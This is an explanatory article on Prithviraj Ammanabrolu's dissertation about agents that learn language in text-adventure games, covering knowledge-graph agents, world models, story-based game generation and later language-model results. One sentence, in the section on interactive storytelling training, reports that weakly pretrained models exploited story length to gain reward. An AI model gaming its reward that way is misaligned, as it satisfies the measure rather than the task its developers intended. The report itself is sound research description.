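# Prithviraj Ammanabrolu's doctoral dissertation, "Language Learning in Interactive Environments"

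## The dissertation and its case for learning language through interaction

*Language Learning in Interactive Environments* is the doctoral dissertation that computer scientist Prithviraj Ammanabrolu completed at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2021. It examines how a learning agent, a program that improves with experience, can learn to understand and produce language to achieve a goal. Ammanabrolu studied this question in text-adventure games, simulated worlds that a player perceives through written descriptions and changes by typing commands. The dissertation covers both agents that play these games and systems that generate them.

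Ammanabrolu presented the proposal on 27 March 2020 and defended the dissertation on 14 July 2021. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech was the adviser. Charles Isbell and Devi Parikh of Georgia Tech and Matthew Hausknecht of Microsoft Research were on the committee from the start, and Jason Weston of Facebook AI Research and New York University had joined by the defence. This account draws on the papers from those years and on the abstracts in the public notices of the proposal (Ammanabrolu, 2020) and defence (Ammanabrolu, 2021).

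### A world made of text

The standard example of a text game is Zork, from the late 1970s. *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021) reproduces its opening moves. The player starts in a field west of a white house, beside a small mailbox. The command "open mailbox" reveals a leaflet, "read leaflet" prints a welcome to the game, and "north" moves the player to the side of the house, where a path leads into trees. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (Jansen, 2021) gives a longer transcript, in which the player climbs one of those trees, takes a jewelled egg from a nest, and later uncovers a locked grating by moving a pile of leaves, but the text doesn't explain what the egg is for or where the key is.

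Ammanabrolu's agents learn to play mostly by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent tries actions, the game awards points for some of them, and the agent adjusts its policy, the rule for picking its next action, to earn more over time. Ammanabrolu and Riedl model a game as a partially observable Markov decision process with seven parts, ⟨S, T, A, Ω, O, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in. T gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, though most transitions in these games are certain. A is the vocabulary for commands, Ω the set of texts the game can print, and O the probability of each text in a given situation. R is the reward, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t.

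"Partially observable" means that the agent sees a paragraph about its immediate surroundings rather than the state itself. That paragraph may not mention the key the agent left three rooms back, so the agent needs a memory. The dissertation's preferred form of memory is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. After the first moves of Zork, the graph might hold (mailbox, in, field) and (leaflet, in, mailbox), and the agent would revise the second triple when it took the leaflet.

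### How the dissertation divides its subject

Ammanabrolu splits the work into operating in these worlds, creating them, and the intersection of the two. The difficulties of operating in them are knowledge representation, commonsense reasoning, and exploration at scale.

Knowledge representation is the memory problem. It resembles a robot's task of mapping a building while finding its way through it, but is harder because a game's geography need not be Euclidean. The agent has to work out from text alone whether a move succeeded and whether it has seen the resulting room before. Objects can also be inside other objects, like food in a refrigerator.

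A commonsense prior is everyday knowledge that a player brings to a game, such as that an axe cuts wood. Games rely heavily on this knowledge and on genre conventions, such as that a coffin in a horror story probably holds a vampire. An agent without such priors has to discover each fact by trial and error. But a game's author can break a convention, for example by inventing a vampire who likes garlic, so the agent must sometimes drop its priors.

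Zork's parser recognises 697 words, and solving the game takes commands of up to five words. That allows 697⁵, or about 1.64 × 10¹⁴, possible commands at every step, compared with on the order of a hundred moves in chess, Go and Atari games. Nearly all of these commands are nonsense. Jansen puts the valid combinations of verb and noun phrase in a typical text world in the thousands, but an agent that starts from nothing has to learn which ones they are. Rewards are also sparse. Ammanabrolu and Riedl describe bottlenecks, which a player can pass only after meeting earlier conditions. In Zork, a monster called a grue eats anyone who enters the dark cellar without a lit lantern. The game gives no points for picking up the lantern, and a player who reaches the cellar without it cannot go back or continue.

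Creating a game consists of generating a world (the rooms, objects and characters, which determine what a player can do) and generating quests (goals that make sense in that world). The dissertation includes game creation partly as a test of understanding. Ammanabrolu and Riedl argue that learned systems tend to generalise over common situations and memorise rare ones, so a high score in a game is weak evidence of understanding. Making a new, coherent instance of the same domain is a harder test. For example, a quest in which the cookies leave the oven before anyone has mixed the dough shows that the system doesn't understand baking.

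The abstract changed little between proposal and defence. "Interactive Fiction" became "Interactive Narratives", and "game-playing and game generation" became operating in environments and creating them. The new terms are broader but refer to much the same thing, since the 2021 paper uses "interactive narratives" as an umbrella term and then restricts itself to games with typed commands. Two additions are more substantive. The later abstract describes the space to explore as "sparse-reward", which fits the attention to bottlenecks, and it says that combining playing and creating should improve generalization as well as language learning. Ammanabrolu promises only to propose how that combination could work, both in these two abstracts and in the version that Riedl's laboratory lists for the finished dissertation on its page of Georgia Tech's *Theses*.

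### The argument for text games

The 2021 paper by Ammanabrolu and Riedl, which the journal *Patterns* published two months after the defence, is the fullest statement of why anyone should study language this way. It is a roadmap with no experiments of its own, and its central claims carry the verbs "hypothesize" and "posit". The reasoning has four steps:

1. People learn language, among other skills, more effectively through interaction and in a context that gives the words something to be about.
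2. Most datasets for language research are static, which may be one reason why agents that use language to pursue goals were still primitive.
3. Text games supply interaction and context without the complications of vision and motor control.
4. Text games should therefore be the environments of choice for training such agents.

The second step's contrast between static datasets and the interactive way humans learn was already familiar. *Mastering the Dungeon* (2018), from Facebook's AI researchers, had already drawn this contrast and used crowdworkers to teach agents commands in a fantasy text adventure. Ammanabrolu and Riedl added the claim that this type of game deserves priority over other environments, along with a list of the problems to be solved.

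### From children to machines

For the premise about people, the roadmap cites work in cognitive science on embodied meaning. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) describes the mechanism in more detail, following the psychologist Michael Tomasello. A child combines two skills, intention reading and pattern finding. When the child hears "bear-gone" as a stuffed bear drops out of sight, they guess what the speaker means from the situation alone. When they hear "ball-gone" as a ball disappears, they compare the two events and extract a reusable pattern, "X-gone", along with the words "bear" and "ball". The pattern then narrows the child's guesses in the next conversation. Guesses can be wrong. One Flemish two-year-old thought the Dutch for "good weekend" was a general goodbye and said it when leaving the room to fetch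 a toy. As the child uses the associations in further conversations, those that work grow stronger and the rest weaken.

Very little of this happens in Zork. No caregiver points at the lantern or has intentions the learner could read. The parser accepts or rejects each command. The descriptions are also in fluent English from the first line, so a learner who knows no English has no wordless scene from which to guess what the words mean. If the evidence about children supports training machines by interaction, it supports richer interaction than most text games offer. LIGHT, a crowdsourced fantasy world in which characters talk to one another, comes somewhat closer.

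Beuls and Van Eecke attribute several weaknesses of large language models, including their need for large amounts of data and their poor logical and pragmatic inference, to training on text alone. The evidence on inference comes from models of the early 2020s and is now outdated. The point about data has held up better. In the more recent *Once Upon a Time* (2025), small language models wrote stories and received feedback on them. One million words of this interactive training improved their storytelling as much as another 410 million words of ordinary next-word prediction.

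That ratio is striking, but it has limits. Interaction improved coherence, creativity and the tracking of characters and objects, but hardly changed grammatical fluency. A model also needed between 20 and 50 million words of ordinary pretraining before interaction helped at all, and models with less pretraining tended to exploit story length to gain reward. For these models, interaction was an efficient way to improve the use of a language they had already learned from static text.

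### Whether a text world is grounded

Grounding means tying words to the situation, objects and actions they are about. Ammanabrolu and Riedl are not quite consistent on whether text games provide it. They recommend the games for "interactive grounded language learning", but they also write that applications such as voice assistants, unlike environments with pictures, require reasoning with "ungrounded natural language", and that text games are good practice for this.

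The two statements are compatible if grounding has two senses. In Zork, the word "lantern" is tied to consequences, since a player who lights the lantern survives the cellar. The game grounds the word in that sense, and a static corpus does not, because a reader cannot light anything. But the game describes those consequences only in more words, and nothing connects "lantern" to how a lantern looks or how heavy it is. Jansen, who counts text worlds as embodied environments, notes that they are easy to build and allow dozens of verbs where a 3D simulator often allows a handful, but that their physics is only conceptual and their transfer to real environments is limited.

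*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is the roadmap's main evidence that the trade is worth making. It presents household tasks, such as heating a potato and putting it on the counter, in two matching versions. One is a text game generated by the TextWorld engine, and the other is a 3D simulation with images and robot-like movements. The agent, BUTLER, learns only in the text version. In the 3D version, an object detector turns each image into a sentence of the form "On table 1, you see a mug 1", the policy learned in the text game picks a command, and a path planner and controller carry it out.

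When agents were given perfect perception and movement, those trained in text had a 34.3% success rate in rooms they had never seen, compared with 23.1% for those trained in the 3D world. Training in text was also about seven times faster. In familiar rooms, however, the text-trained agents had a lower success rate, 27.1% compared with 33.6%. Shridhar and colleagues interpret this as overfitting by the agents trained in the 3D world. Ammanabrolu and Riedl conclude from the results that priors about where objects are and what they are for carry over from text to vision.

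The full results, for single agents that handle all six types of task, show where the transfer leaks:

| Training and test condition | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive training, tested in text | 40% | 35% |
| Same agent type, 3D world, perfect perception and movement | 37% | 26% |
| Same agent type, 3D world, real detector and planner | 19% | 10% |
| As above, with goals in people's own words | 8% | 3% |
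| Static demonstrations, 3D world, real detector and planner | 6% | 5% |

Some of the loss comes from facts that the text version leaves out. For example, a large pot fits into any microwave in TextWorld but not in the simulator. The detector accounts for more of the loss. BUTLER still transferred better than agents that worked from image features, which managed 6.0% and 4.5% in new rooms, but it relied on a separately trained vision system to translate the visual scenes into the kind of text its policy was trained on. The experiment therefore supports text games as a place to learn plans, while leaving another component to link words to the objects perceived.

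ALFWorld also contains a fairly direct test of interaction against static data. Shridhar and colleagues compared BUTLER with the same network trained on an equally large set of recorded demonstrations. In text, on new rooms, BUTLER scored 37% and the other network 9%. The gap is partly due to a search procedure that lets BUTLER try another wording when a command fails, but without it BUTLER still scored 22%, more than double the other network's score. But while BUTLER acted in the game during training, a rule-based expert supplied the correct action for the situations it reached. Shridhar and colleagues had first tried reinforcement learning, without success. They estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

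### After pretraining on static text

Large language models have since removed that obstacle, because a model trained on enough static English text writes valid commands from the outset. This is evidence against a strong reading of the roadmap, that an agent must interact to acquire language at all. A weaker reading, that training on static text alone leaves an agent poor at using language to get things done, has held up much better.

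Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, applied reinforcement learning to pretrained Qwen models in the same games. The models had to write commands without a list of valid ones, a condition under which reinforcement learning had failed in 2020. Success on unseen ALFWorld text tasks rose from about 47% before training to 74% after it. In a small TextWorld game with two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 17% to 88%. With four times as many rooms and objects, it improved from 3% to 51%. The models therefore learned a good deal from interaction that they had not learned from static pretraining alone.

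It is less clear than Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest how much of this needs interaction and how much could come from examples. They conclude that reinforcement learning is essential for generalization, but in their budget experiment, a model that studied 100 recorded solutions to the small game and never practised solved 55% of a harder set, while a model with 60 solutions and 400 practice games solved 59%. Practice alone, over 5,000 games, gave 12%. The four-point advantage is slight, especially as scores on the harder set vary erratically (without practice, 80 solutions gave 29%, a lower score than 60 solutions gave). It is safer to conclude that recorded solutions reduce the amount of practice needed, since 60 solutions and 400 games brought the model to 85% on the small game, nearly the level that took 5,000 games without any solutions.

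Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a decisive shift from training agents on static datasets to training them in live environments. It argues that fixed examples limit an agent to the quality of its demonstrators, whereas interaction limits it to the quality of the reward. The roadmap made a similar complaint about static data, which is now ordinary engineering advice. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an agent that learns its language inside an environment. Its models, with under 50 million parameters, were trained from scratch on interaction histories and outperformed the expert they had learned from on a dialogue version of ALFWorld. However, that expert was a large language model, so the small agents still depended indirectly on training from static text.

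The last step of the argument, that text games should be the environments of choice, has the least support. The PEARLS Lab, Ammanabrolu's group at the University of California, San Diego, still makes the claim in nearly the same words in *Teach agents to operate in complex text-based simulations*. Games in text form are still used for training. *GlyphBench* (2026) renders a large collection of games as grids of characters for this purpose and reports gains from reinforcement learning on all six of its standard suites. To serve as general training environments, however, text games would have to teach skills that carry over to other environments, and Wang and Ammanabrolu found that this failed even between two closely related text games, ALFWorld and TextWorld. ALFWorld's text version runs on the TextWorld engine, yet when they trained a model on demonstrations from one and then let it practise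 in the other, its policy collapsed, whichever came first.

A model that learns through interaction can also pick up habits specific to its training environment. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a model practised calling software tools one at a time and getting a reply before the next call, just as a player in a text game enters one command and gets one reply. Its accuracy on multi-turn conversations rose from 34% to 58%, but it nearly stopped making several calls at once, even when a task required them. It scored 26.9 points higher than a sibling model on a customer-service test and 10.6 points lower on a software-repair test.

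## Agents that learn to play text games

Between 2018 and 2020, Ammanabrolu and several co-authors built a series of agents that play text games. All of them use a knowledge graph as memory, and each new agent addresses a weakness of the previous one.

### KG-DQN: a graph as memory and filter

*Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2018) introduced the first of these agents, KG-DQN. It keeps a record of what it has read and uses that record to discard unpromising commands. Earlier agents chose each command from the current description alone, and most considered every possible command at every step.

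After each command, a program called OpenIE extracts triples from the game's reply, and a few hand-written rules add facts that OpenIE tends to miss. If the agent goes east from a basement and reads about a chamber with a bed stand, the graph gains (chamber, has, bed stand) and (chamber, east of, basement). These facts about rooms stay in the graph. Triples that begin with "you" describe the agent's current situation, so the rules delete them after every command, except those that list what the agent is carrying, such as (you, have, cubical key).

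The agent then scores each command. A command gets one point for each of its objects that is in the graph, and another point if a directed path in the graph joins its two objects. Suppose the graph holds (mailbox, in, field) and (leaflet, in, mailbox):

| Command | Objects in the graph | Path between two objects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| take leaflet from mailbox | 2 | yes | 3 |
| open mailbox | 1 | only one object | 1 |
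| unlock grating with key | 0 | no | 0 |

Only the top-scoring commands stay on the list. The score ignores the verb, so "eat mailbox" scores as high as "open mailbox", and the agent still has to learn the difference from rewards. Pruning can also remove a command needed for the quest if the agent hasn't yet seen the objects involved, so some of the agent's random exploratory moves come from the unpruned list.

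A neural network chooses among the remaining commands. It turns the graph and the latest description into one vector, s, and each command into another, a. The dot product s · a is the command's Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Ammanabrolu and Riedl pretrained parts of this network on perfect playthroughs of 160 similar games by treating each move as the answer to the question "What action should be taken?"

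They tested KG-DQN on two sizes of TextWorld game. The small game had 10 rooms, a five-step quest and 143 possible commands, and the large one had 20 rooms, a ten-step quest and 562 commands. On the small game, KG-DQN reached the maximum reward about 40% faster than the best baseline, LSTM-DQN, which has no graph. On the large game, no agent reached the maximum, but LSTM-DQN took more than 300 episodes to get as far as KG-DQN.

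The graph sped up training but did not make the trained agent play better. Once trained, KG-DQN finished the small game in 73.7 steps on average and LSTM-DQN in 72.4. On the large game the averages were 265.9 and 260.3, and Ammanabrolu and Riedl found no statistically significant difference. Pruning and pretraining had a larger effect on the number of steps. KG-DQN needed 131.7 steps on the small game without pruning and 97.3 without pretraining.

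People found these games hard too. Players without instructions never finished a quest and gave up after nearly 200 steps, while players who knew the steps finished the large game in 23.

### Transfer from guides and other games

KG-DQN starts each game with an empty graph, so pruning has little effect in the opening moves. Its pretraining also needs a supply of very similar games, which is rarely available outside TextWorld. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Knowledge Graphs*, Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2019) tried to give the agent a commonsense prior from other sources.

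They transferred a starting graph of general facts extracted from online guides to text games, network weights from the question-answering pretraining, and the full set of network weights from an agent that had already played another game of the same genre. They didn't transfer the earlier game's map, since its rooms don't exist in the new game.

In *9:05*, a game about an office worker's morning, full transfer cut the average solution from 1,267 steps to 275. In the horror game *Anchorhead*, an agent without transfer stalled at a reward of about 7 out of 43 and never finished. Starting from the guide's facts raised the final reward to 26.6, question-answering pretraining alone to 24.8, and the full combination to 39.9. The agent without transfer stalled where the game requires the command "look up Verlac", a name it had never come across. Agents with only part of the transfer spent a relatively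 long time there before moving on, and full transfer shortened the delay.

These are large gains, but the agents had a lot of help. Ammanabrolu and Riedl used only the first chapter of *Anchorhead*, removed commands irrelevant to it, and gave extra reward whenever the agent made a move from a perfect walkthrough. The fully trained agent still took about 4,300 steps to finish a section a perfect player finishes in 39. The results are good evidence that knowledge from one text can speed up learning in another, but weaker evidence that the agent could have learned the unmodified game.

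### KG-A2C: composing commands

Both of these systems picked commands from a list. In *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020) built an agent that composes its own commands. They tested it in Jericho, a platform that lets programs play human-written text games.

KG-A2C picks a template, such as "put _ in _", and then fills in the blanks. Zork has 237 templates with up to two blanks each, which gives 237 × 697², or about 1.15 × 10⁸, possible commands. That is about a millionth of the number of five-word strings, but still far too many to try. The graph narrows the choice further because only words in the graph may fill a blank. An agent that has seen a sword and a lantern can try to take either, but not a painting it hasn't seen. The agent occasionally allows other words at random to cover cases like "Verlac".

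Training uses a method called advantage actor-critic. One part of the network, the critic, estimates V(s), the reward to expect from state s. The other part, the actor, composes the command. If a command earns reward r and leads to state s′, its advantage is

A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

averaged over possible outcomes. Training makes the chosen template and words more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Two further losses push the actor towards templates that work in the current state and towards words in the graph. To find the working templates, Jericho tests which commands would change the game world. A last term discourages the agent from settling on one course too early.

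Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht compared KG-A2C with Template-DQN, an agent that uses the same templates without a graph. In their results, KG-A2C scored higher on 16 of 28 games, tied on 7 and scored lower on 5. In five of the ties, neither agent scored any points. In Zork, KG-A2C averaged 34 points out of 350 and Template-DQN averaged 9.9. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because KG-A2C learned from 32 copies of the game at once and Template-DQN from one.

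Ablations, tests that remove one component at a time, cast doubt on the graph's contribution. In Zork, a version without the graph also reached about 34 points, only slightly more slowly. Across all 28 games, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht reported that the graph's limit on words helped in 10 and hurt in 6, although their table of scores shows 9 and 7. Other components mattered far more, since the agent scored nothing without Jericho's information about valid commands and only 8 points without templates.

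An agent can collect roughly 34 points in Zork before it has to fight a troll. Ten people who knew text games but not Zork did somewhat better on the whole. Five reached about 40 points before the troll killed them, two reached about 70, and three died with 5 to 15.

### Q*BERT and the unlit cellar

In *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules for building the graph with a language model, and then examined why agents stall. Their agent, Q*BERT, fills its graph with the model's answers to questions about each description, such as "What am I carrying?" and "What objects are around me?" They trained the model on about 221,000 question-answer pairs from text games other than the nine they tested on. Q*BERT learned faster than KG-A2C but ended with similar scores on seven of the nine games.

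The bottleneck at Zork's unlit cellar shows why reading the game's text better wasn't enough. Entering the cellar earns 25 points, but taking the lantern needed to survive there earns none. An agent that seeks points therefore learns to go in without the lantern, and it keeps repeating the route that leads to its death.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues define such bottlenecks with a dependency graph, which arranges the states of a game in levels so that each state comes after those it depends on. A bottleneck is a state that is alone on its level and has some reward beyond it. The agent can't see this graph, so it has to infer a bottleneck from its lack of progress.

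The extended agent, MC!Q*BERT, measures progress by what it learns as well as by its score. It earns an additional reward, r_IM, for each triple that has never been in its graph before. The total reward at step t is

rₜ = r_g + α · r_IM · (r_g + ε) / r_max,

where r_g is the game's reward, r_max is the maximum score, α sets the weight of the bonus, and ε is a small constant. The scaling keeps curiosity from outweighing the quest. If neither the score nor the graph improves for a set number of steps, the agent concludes that it is stuck. It then goes back through the states on its best route, starting with the latest, and trains a new policy from each one until it finds a policy that scores higher. It adds this policy to a chain and continues.

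In Zork, picking up the lantern earns the bonus, so the agent has a reason to do it before going down. MC!Q*BERT became the first learning agent to get past the grue, and it went on to find a painting. The table gives the best scores, averaged over five runs:

| Game (maximum) | KG-A2C | Q*BERT | With policy chain | With chain and graph reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I (350) | 35 | 35 | 32 | 41.6 |
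| Detective (360) | 214 | 274 | 320 | 330 |
| Ludicorp (150) | 19 | 19 | 19 | 22.8 |
| Pentari (70) | 56 | 56 | 56 | 58 |
| Ztuu (100) | 9 | 5 | 5 | 11.8 |
| Deephome (300) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Library (30) | 19 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Balances (51) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Temple (35) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In Zork, backtracking helped only when the agent also had the graph reward. Without that reward, the agent went straight for the kitchen and cellar, forgot an easy five points for the jewelled egg, and never got past the grue. Go-Explore, an established method that also returns to promising states, scored 31. In Detective, most of the improvement came from the chain, and in Deephome the graph reward slightly lowered the score.

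MC!Q*BERT also relies on the game responding the same way each time, because it returns to earlier states and replays fixed policies. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comparing MC!Q*BERT only with agents that make the same assumption. Even with these methods, MC!Q*BERT scored 41.6 points, which is about where half of the first-time human players died.

### Playing without the meaning of words

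These agents were trained and scored on the same game, so they may have memorised it. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) tested whether they had. Hausknecht also co-authored KG-A2C and Q*BERT and served on the dissertation committee.

Yao and colleagues took DRRN, a strong agent that chooses from a list of valid commands, and replaced every description and command with a hash, a number computed from the text. They used each hash to generate a fixed random vector. "Open trap" might become 0x16bb, and two descriptions that differed by one word became unrelated, so a person couldn't play the game. In another version, they kept the words of the commands but reduced each description to the name of the location.

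Across 12 Jericho games, with three runs each, the ordinary agent averaged 21% of the available points and the hashed agent 25%. The hashed agent did worse on only one game, Zork I, where it scored 35.5 against 39.4. Most of its lead came from Pentari, where it nearly doubled the ordinary agent's score, so it is safer to conclude that the two were equal. The version given only location names scored 12%. The agent could score well without knowing what the words meant, though it had to be able to tell situations apart.

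Yao and colleagues also tried to make the agent use meaning. They trained it to look at the descriptions before and after a command and predict what the command was, and rewarded it for exploring where it predicted poorly. To predict "open trap", the network has to represent what changed in the room. This agent's average final score was 23%, about the same as the other versions, but its best score in Zork I averaged 87, while no run of any other version scored above 55.

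The difference was clearer in a new game. After training each agent on Zork I, Yao and colleagues froze the part of its network that processes text and retrained the rest on Zork III. The agent that had learned to predict commands scored about 1 point out of 7, and the hashed agent about 0.3. The ordinary agent scored even lower, so the text representation it had learned was less useful in the new game than the hashed agent's random numbers.

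A high score in a single game is therefore poor evidence of language learning. This also applies to the knowledge-graph agents, although Yao and colleagues didn't test them. Hashing whole descriptions would disable these agents, because they have to extract objects from sentences and put the words into commands. But for much of this, the agent only needs to recognise a word when it appears again. If someone consistently replaced each word with a made-up one and adapted the extraction rules to match, the graph could still hold the same map and filter the same commands.

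The parts of this work that apply what was learned from one text to another give better evidence of language learning. Facts from a guide helped the agent in *Anchorhead*, which would have been impossible if it had treated each description as an arbitrary code. Q*BERT's question-answering model was also tested on games it hadn't trained on, and it gave exactly the right answer between 8% and 64% of the time, depending on the game. It did worst on *Deephome*, where Q*BERT scored only one point.

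Yao and colleagues recommended testing agents on unseen games and making them generate commands without a list of valid ones. KG-A2C only partly met the second condition. It composed its own commands but learned nothing when it had no valid commands to train on.

### Language models at the same games

Pretrained language models have everyday knowledge and can write fluent commands even in a game they have never practiced. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Ammanabrolu co-wrote, tested 34 of them on 122 games, giving them almost no instructions. The best models did well on generated games, but none reached 15% on the 54 human-written games from Jericho.

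Each model had only 100 steps per game, enough for a perfect player to collect 57% of the Jericho points, so the limit explains part of the low score but not most of it. Cui and colleagues found that models repeated failed commands and acted on outdated information about the game world. In Zork, some failed to infer that they needed a light to deal with the grue, although the researchers suspected that the models had trained on transcripts of the game, because one model referred to it in its reasoning. Familiarity with a game evidently didn't ensure that a model kept track of its own position in it, which the earlier agents did with a knowledge graph.

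The project page hosted by Microsoft lists a slightly higher best score on Jericho, 16.1% for OpenAI's o3, but no models from 2026. Other tests give a better idea of recent progress. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* describes one run of Zork I per model, with the manual and a guide to winning provided. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 of 350 points. According to an update from April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro got almost to the end, but the accompanying table gives it only 15 points, which is hard to reconcile with that account. A person with the same material scored all 350.

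Practice also helps agents. Wizwand's *Text-based Game Playing on Jericho* lists results from May 2026 for the agent APEX, which played 50 episodes of each game. It scored 73 in Zork I and 103.4 in Deephome, compared with 41.6 and 6 for MC!Q*BERT. APEX did better in six of the eight games both agents played and slightly worse in Detective and Pentari, though the two sets of scores may not measure quite the same thing.

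Guides and transcripts of the classic games are all over the internet, so a new game is a cleaner test. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes one that its author wrote in April 2026. It has only ten rooms, and the player must find three keys and work out how to turn a rotating room with a crank. Models failed to solve it until later that year, when an agent built on Claude Opus 5 escaped.

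## World models, generated worlds and dialogue

The agents described so far remember what they have read. A human player also looks ahead, for example by expecting a locked chest to hold something valuable. In 2021, Ammanabrolu and Riedl tried to give agents this foresight with a world model, a learned model that predicts how the world will change after an action.

### Predicting what a command will change

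In *Modeling Worlds in Text*, Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021) introduced JerichoWorld, a dataset of moves from human-written games. A simple agent collected it by following a walkthrough of each game and leaving the route at intervals to try random valid commands. For each state, the dataset gives the game's text, the commands that would change the world, and a knowledge graph taken from the game engine's internal records.

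This graph can contain facts the player has not yet seen. If the text mentions a locked chest in a cellar, the graph may already contain (sword, in, chest). Q\*BERT's question-answering method copies its answers from the text, so it cannot predict a sword the text hasn't mentioned. The training set has 24,198 examples from 27 games, and the test set has 7,836 from nine other games, the same ones Q\*BERT played.

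Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021), in *Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments*, trained a model called the Worldformer on this data. It takes the current text, graph and valid commands, plus the command the player chose, and predicts the next graph and set of valid commands.

The Worldformer generates only the triples that the command adds to the graph. If a player in Zork walks north from the front of the house, the graph gains (you, in, North of House). A player can be in only one place at a time, so a rule then deletes (you, in, West of House). Similar rules cover objects, and a dictionary identifies contradictory attributes such as open and closed. Generating only the additions shortens the average output from 8.7 triples to 3.4.

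The order of words within a triple matters, since a leaflet in a mailbox is not a mailbox in a leaflet. The order of the triples does not. An ordinary text generator treats the whole output as one sequence of tokens, y₁ to y_M, and learns to maximise

P(Y | X) = ∏ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X),

where X is the input. Under this formula, a model can lose credit for producing the right triples in a different order from the training data. The Worldformer instead treats its output as a set of sequences, with probability

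P(Y_set | X) = ∏ p(y′ᵢ | X).

Each y′ᵢ is a complete triple or command. The model predicts its tokens from left to right, and each token depends only on the input and on earlier tokens in the same triple or command. The model therefore cannot use one predicted triple to help predict another, even when the two facts usually occur together.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches on the nine unseen games:

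| Model | Whole triples | Single words in the graph | Valid commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldformer | 39.2 | 51.3 | 23.2 |
| Q\*BERT's question answering | 32.8 | 53.6 | – |
| GATA-World, which predicts changes as one sequence | 24.1 | 35.3 | – |
| Ordinary sequence model | 14.3 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| Extraction rules | 4.7 | 13.1 | – |
| CALM, a language model tuned on human play | – | – | 13.8 |

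The Worldformer was best at matching whole triples, but on single words the difference between it and question answering was not statistically significant. Nearly half of its lead in triples comes from *Deephome*, where it matched 42% of them and question answering matched 4%. In *Zork I*, question answering was slightly ahead.

The 39% score is hard to judge in absolute terms because, on average, about five of the nearly nine triples in a graph carry over from the previous state, which the Worldformer receives as input, and none of the baselines simply copies that state. The score for commands is easier to interpret. The Worldformer found two or three of every ten commands that would work.

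In the ablations, predicting the full graph instead of the changes lowered the match on triples the most, to 29.3%. Training the model to predict only graphs, not commands, lowered it to 32.6%. Replacing the set-of-sequences method with the ordinary sequence formula lowered it to 35.9%, a drop about as large as the maximum standard deviation that Ammanabrolu and Riedl give for their three runs. The evidence for the set-of-sequences method is clearer for commands, where the score fell from 23.2% to 20.1% without it and the runs varied less. All these experiments tested only prediction, and no agent used the Worldformer to choose its moves.

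### From a story to playable rooms

A system that creates a game has no state to start from, so in *Bringing Stories Alive*, Ammanabrolu, Cheung and colleagues (2020) started from the plots of existing stories. They collected summaries of 695 fairy tales and 536 mysteries from Wikipedia and built AskBERT, a system that turns a plot into a map.

AskBERT puts questions to a pretrained question-answering model. It asks "Who is a character in the story?", hides the answer, and asks again until the model finds no more characters. It does the same for locations and objects. To connect them, it picks a location and asks what is in it and which places a visitor can reach from it. The probability of a link between two entities x and u is the average of the results from both directions,

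P(x, u) = (p(x, u) + p(u, x)) / 2.

A GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on plots from the same genre then writes the descriptions. Its prompt contains the story up to the first mention of the person or thing, followed by a question such as "Who is the prince?" The game engine Evennia converts the graph and descriptions into rooms a player can walk through.

The results could be odd. In a game based on a Sherlock Holmes story, three characters stand in a bank vault about three feet high and one and a half feet wide.

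Ammanabrolu and colleagues first tested the maps alone. They asked 130 people to rank three graphs of the same story in each genre, using ten stories per genre. One graph came from AskBERT, one came from hand-written extraction rules, and the third linked AskBERT's characters, places and objects at random. AskBERT's graphs had the best median rank for coherence in both genres. They also ranked best for genre resemblance in fairy tales, but the differences in resemblance were not significant in mysteries.

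A further 75 people played complete games, 39 of them mysteries and 36 fairy tales. Each person played AskBERT's game and one alternative, and said which was better. The table shows the percentage who preferred the alternative:

| Genre and question | Random links | Rules and templates | Human-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery: more interesting | 45 | 72 | 69 |
| Mystery: more coherent | 36 | 45 | 69 |
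| Mystery: closer to genre | 45 | 38 | 75 |
| Fairy tale: more interesting | 42 | 37 | 64 |
| Fairy tale: more coherent | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| Fairy tale: closer to genre | 25 | 37 | 69 |

Players generally preferred the human-made games, although they judged AskBERT's fairy tale about as coherent as the human one. AskBERT's advantage over rules was larger in fairy tales, which Ammanabrolu and colleagues attribute to its knowledge of a genre where everyday expectations often fail. That explanation is plausible, but the study used only one story per genre and about a dozen players per comparison. The players had no puzzles to solve and finished by exploring half of the rooms and examining half of the things in them.

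Other systems generate the story during play. AI Dungeon writes new branches in response to whatever the player types. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) credits it with pioneering the move from solving prewritten worlds to co-creating open-ended ones.

### Quests from recipes

A game also needs quests. In *Toward Automated Quest Generation in Text-Adventure Games*, Ammanabrolu, Broniec and colleagues (2019) limited quest generation to cooking because a recipe is already a series of steps towards a goal. The player has to find, prepare and combine the ingredients.

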